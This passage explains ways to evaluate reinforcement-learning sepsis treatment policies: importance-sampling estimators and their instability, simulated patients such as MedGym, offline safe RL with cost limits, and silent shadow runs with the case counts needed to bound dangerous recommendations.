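A more formal approach reweights past patients by how likely the new policy would have been to give the treatments they received. If the policy recommends a single treatment at each step, patients count only if they received the recommended treatment every time. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, patients had an average of 13 steps. If a policy agreed with the physicians 70% of the time, independently at each step, it would match only about 1% of 13-step records throughout. That would reduce their test set of about 3,900 patients to fewer than 40.

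Fang and colleagues' estimates show that the results can be too unstable to support a safety decision. One standard estimator, weighted importance sampling, ranked their policy first of ten, while another, the doubly robust estimator, ranked it last and put a policy of always giving the maximum dose second.

### Testing without putting patients at risk

Simulated patients allow experiments that would be unethical on real ones. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built such patients for *MedGym* from intensive-care records, using a separate model for each person. For sepsis, they measure treatment benefit with an organ-failure score and safety with blood lactate, and report the two separately so that a good average cannot mask poor safety. They compare *MedGym* with four other medical benchmarks on timing, personalisation and safety, but not on conflicts between experts' rules.

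A simulator built from past treatment is least reliable for doses that doctors avoided, which are the ones a prohibition concerns. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) instead sets explicit limits on safety costs, based on measures of the patient's condition. A tester can check whether these limits are met, though someone still has to choose them.

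After simulation, the hospital can run the rule silently alongside normal care. The machine records what it would have allowed without showing anyone treating the patient, and reviewers examine the cases where the doctor did something different. This tests the rule itself, whereas in a trial with visible alerts the results could also depend on whether doctors override the warnings. But a silent run doesn't show what would have happened to a patient if the doctor had followed the machine.

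A silent run also has to cover enough cases. If reviewers find no dangerous permissions in 300 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no dangerous permissions, and the count restarts whenever the hospital changes the rule.
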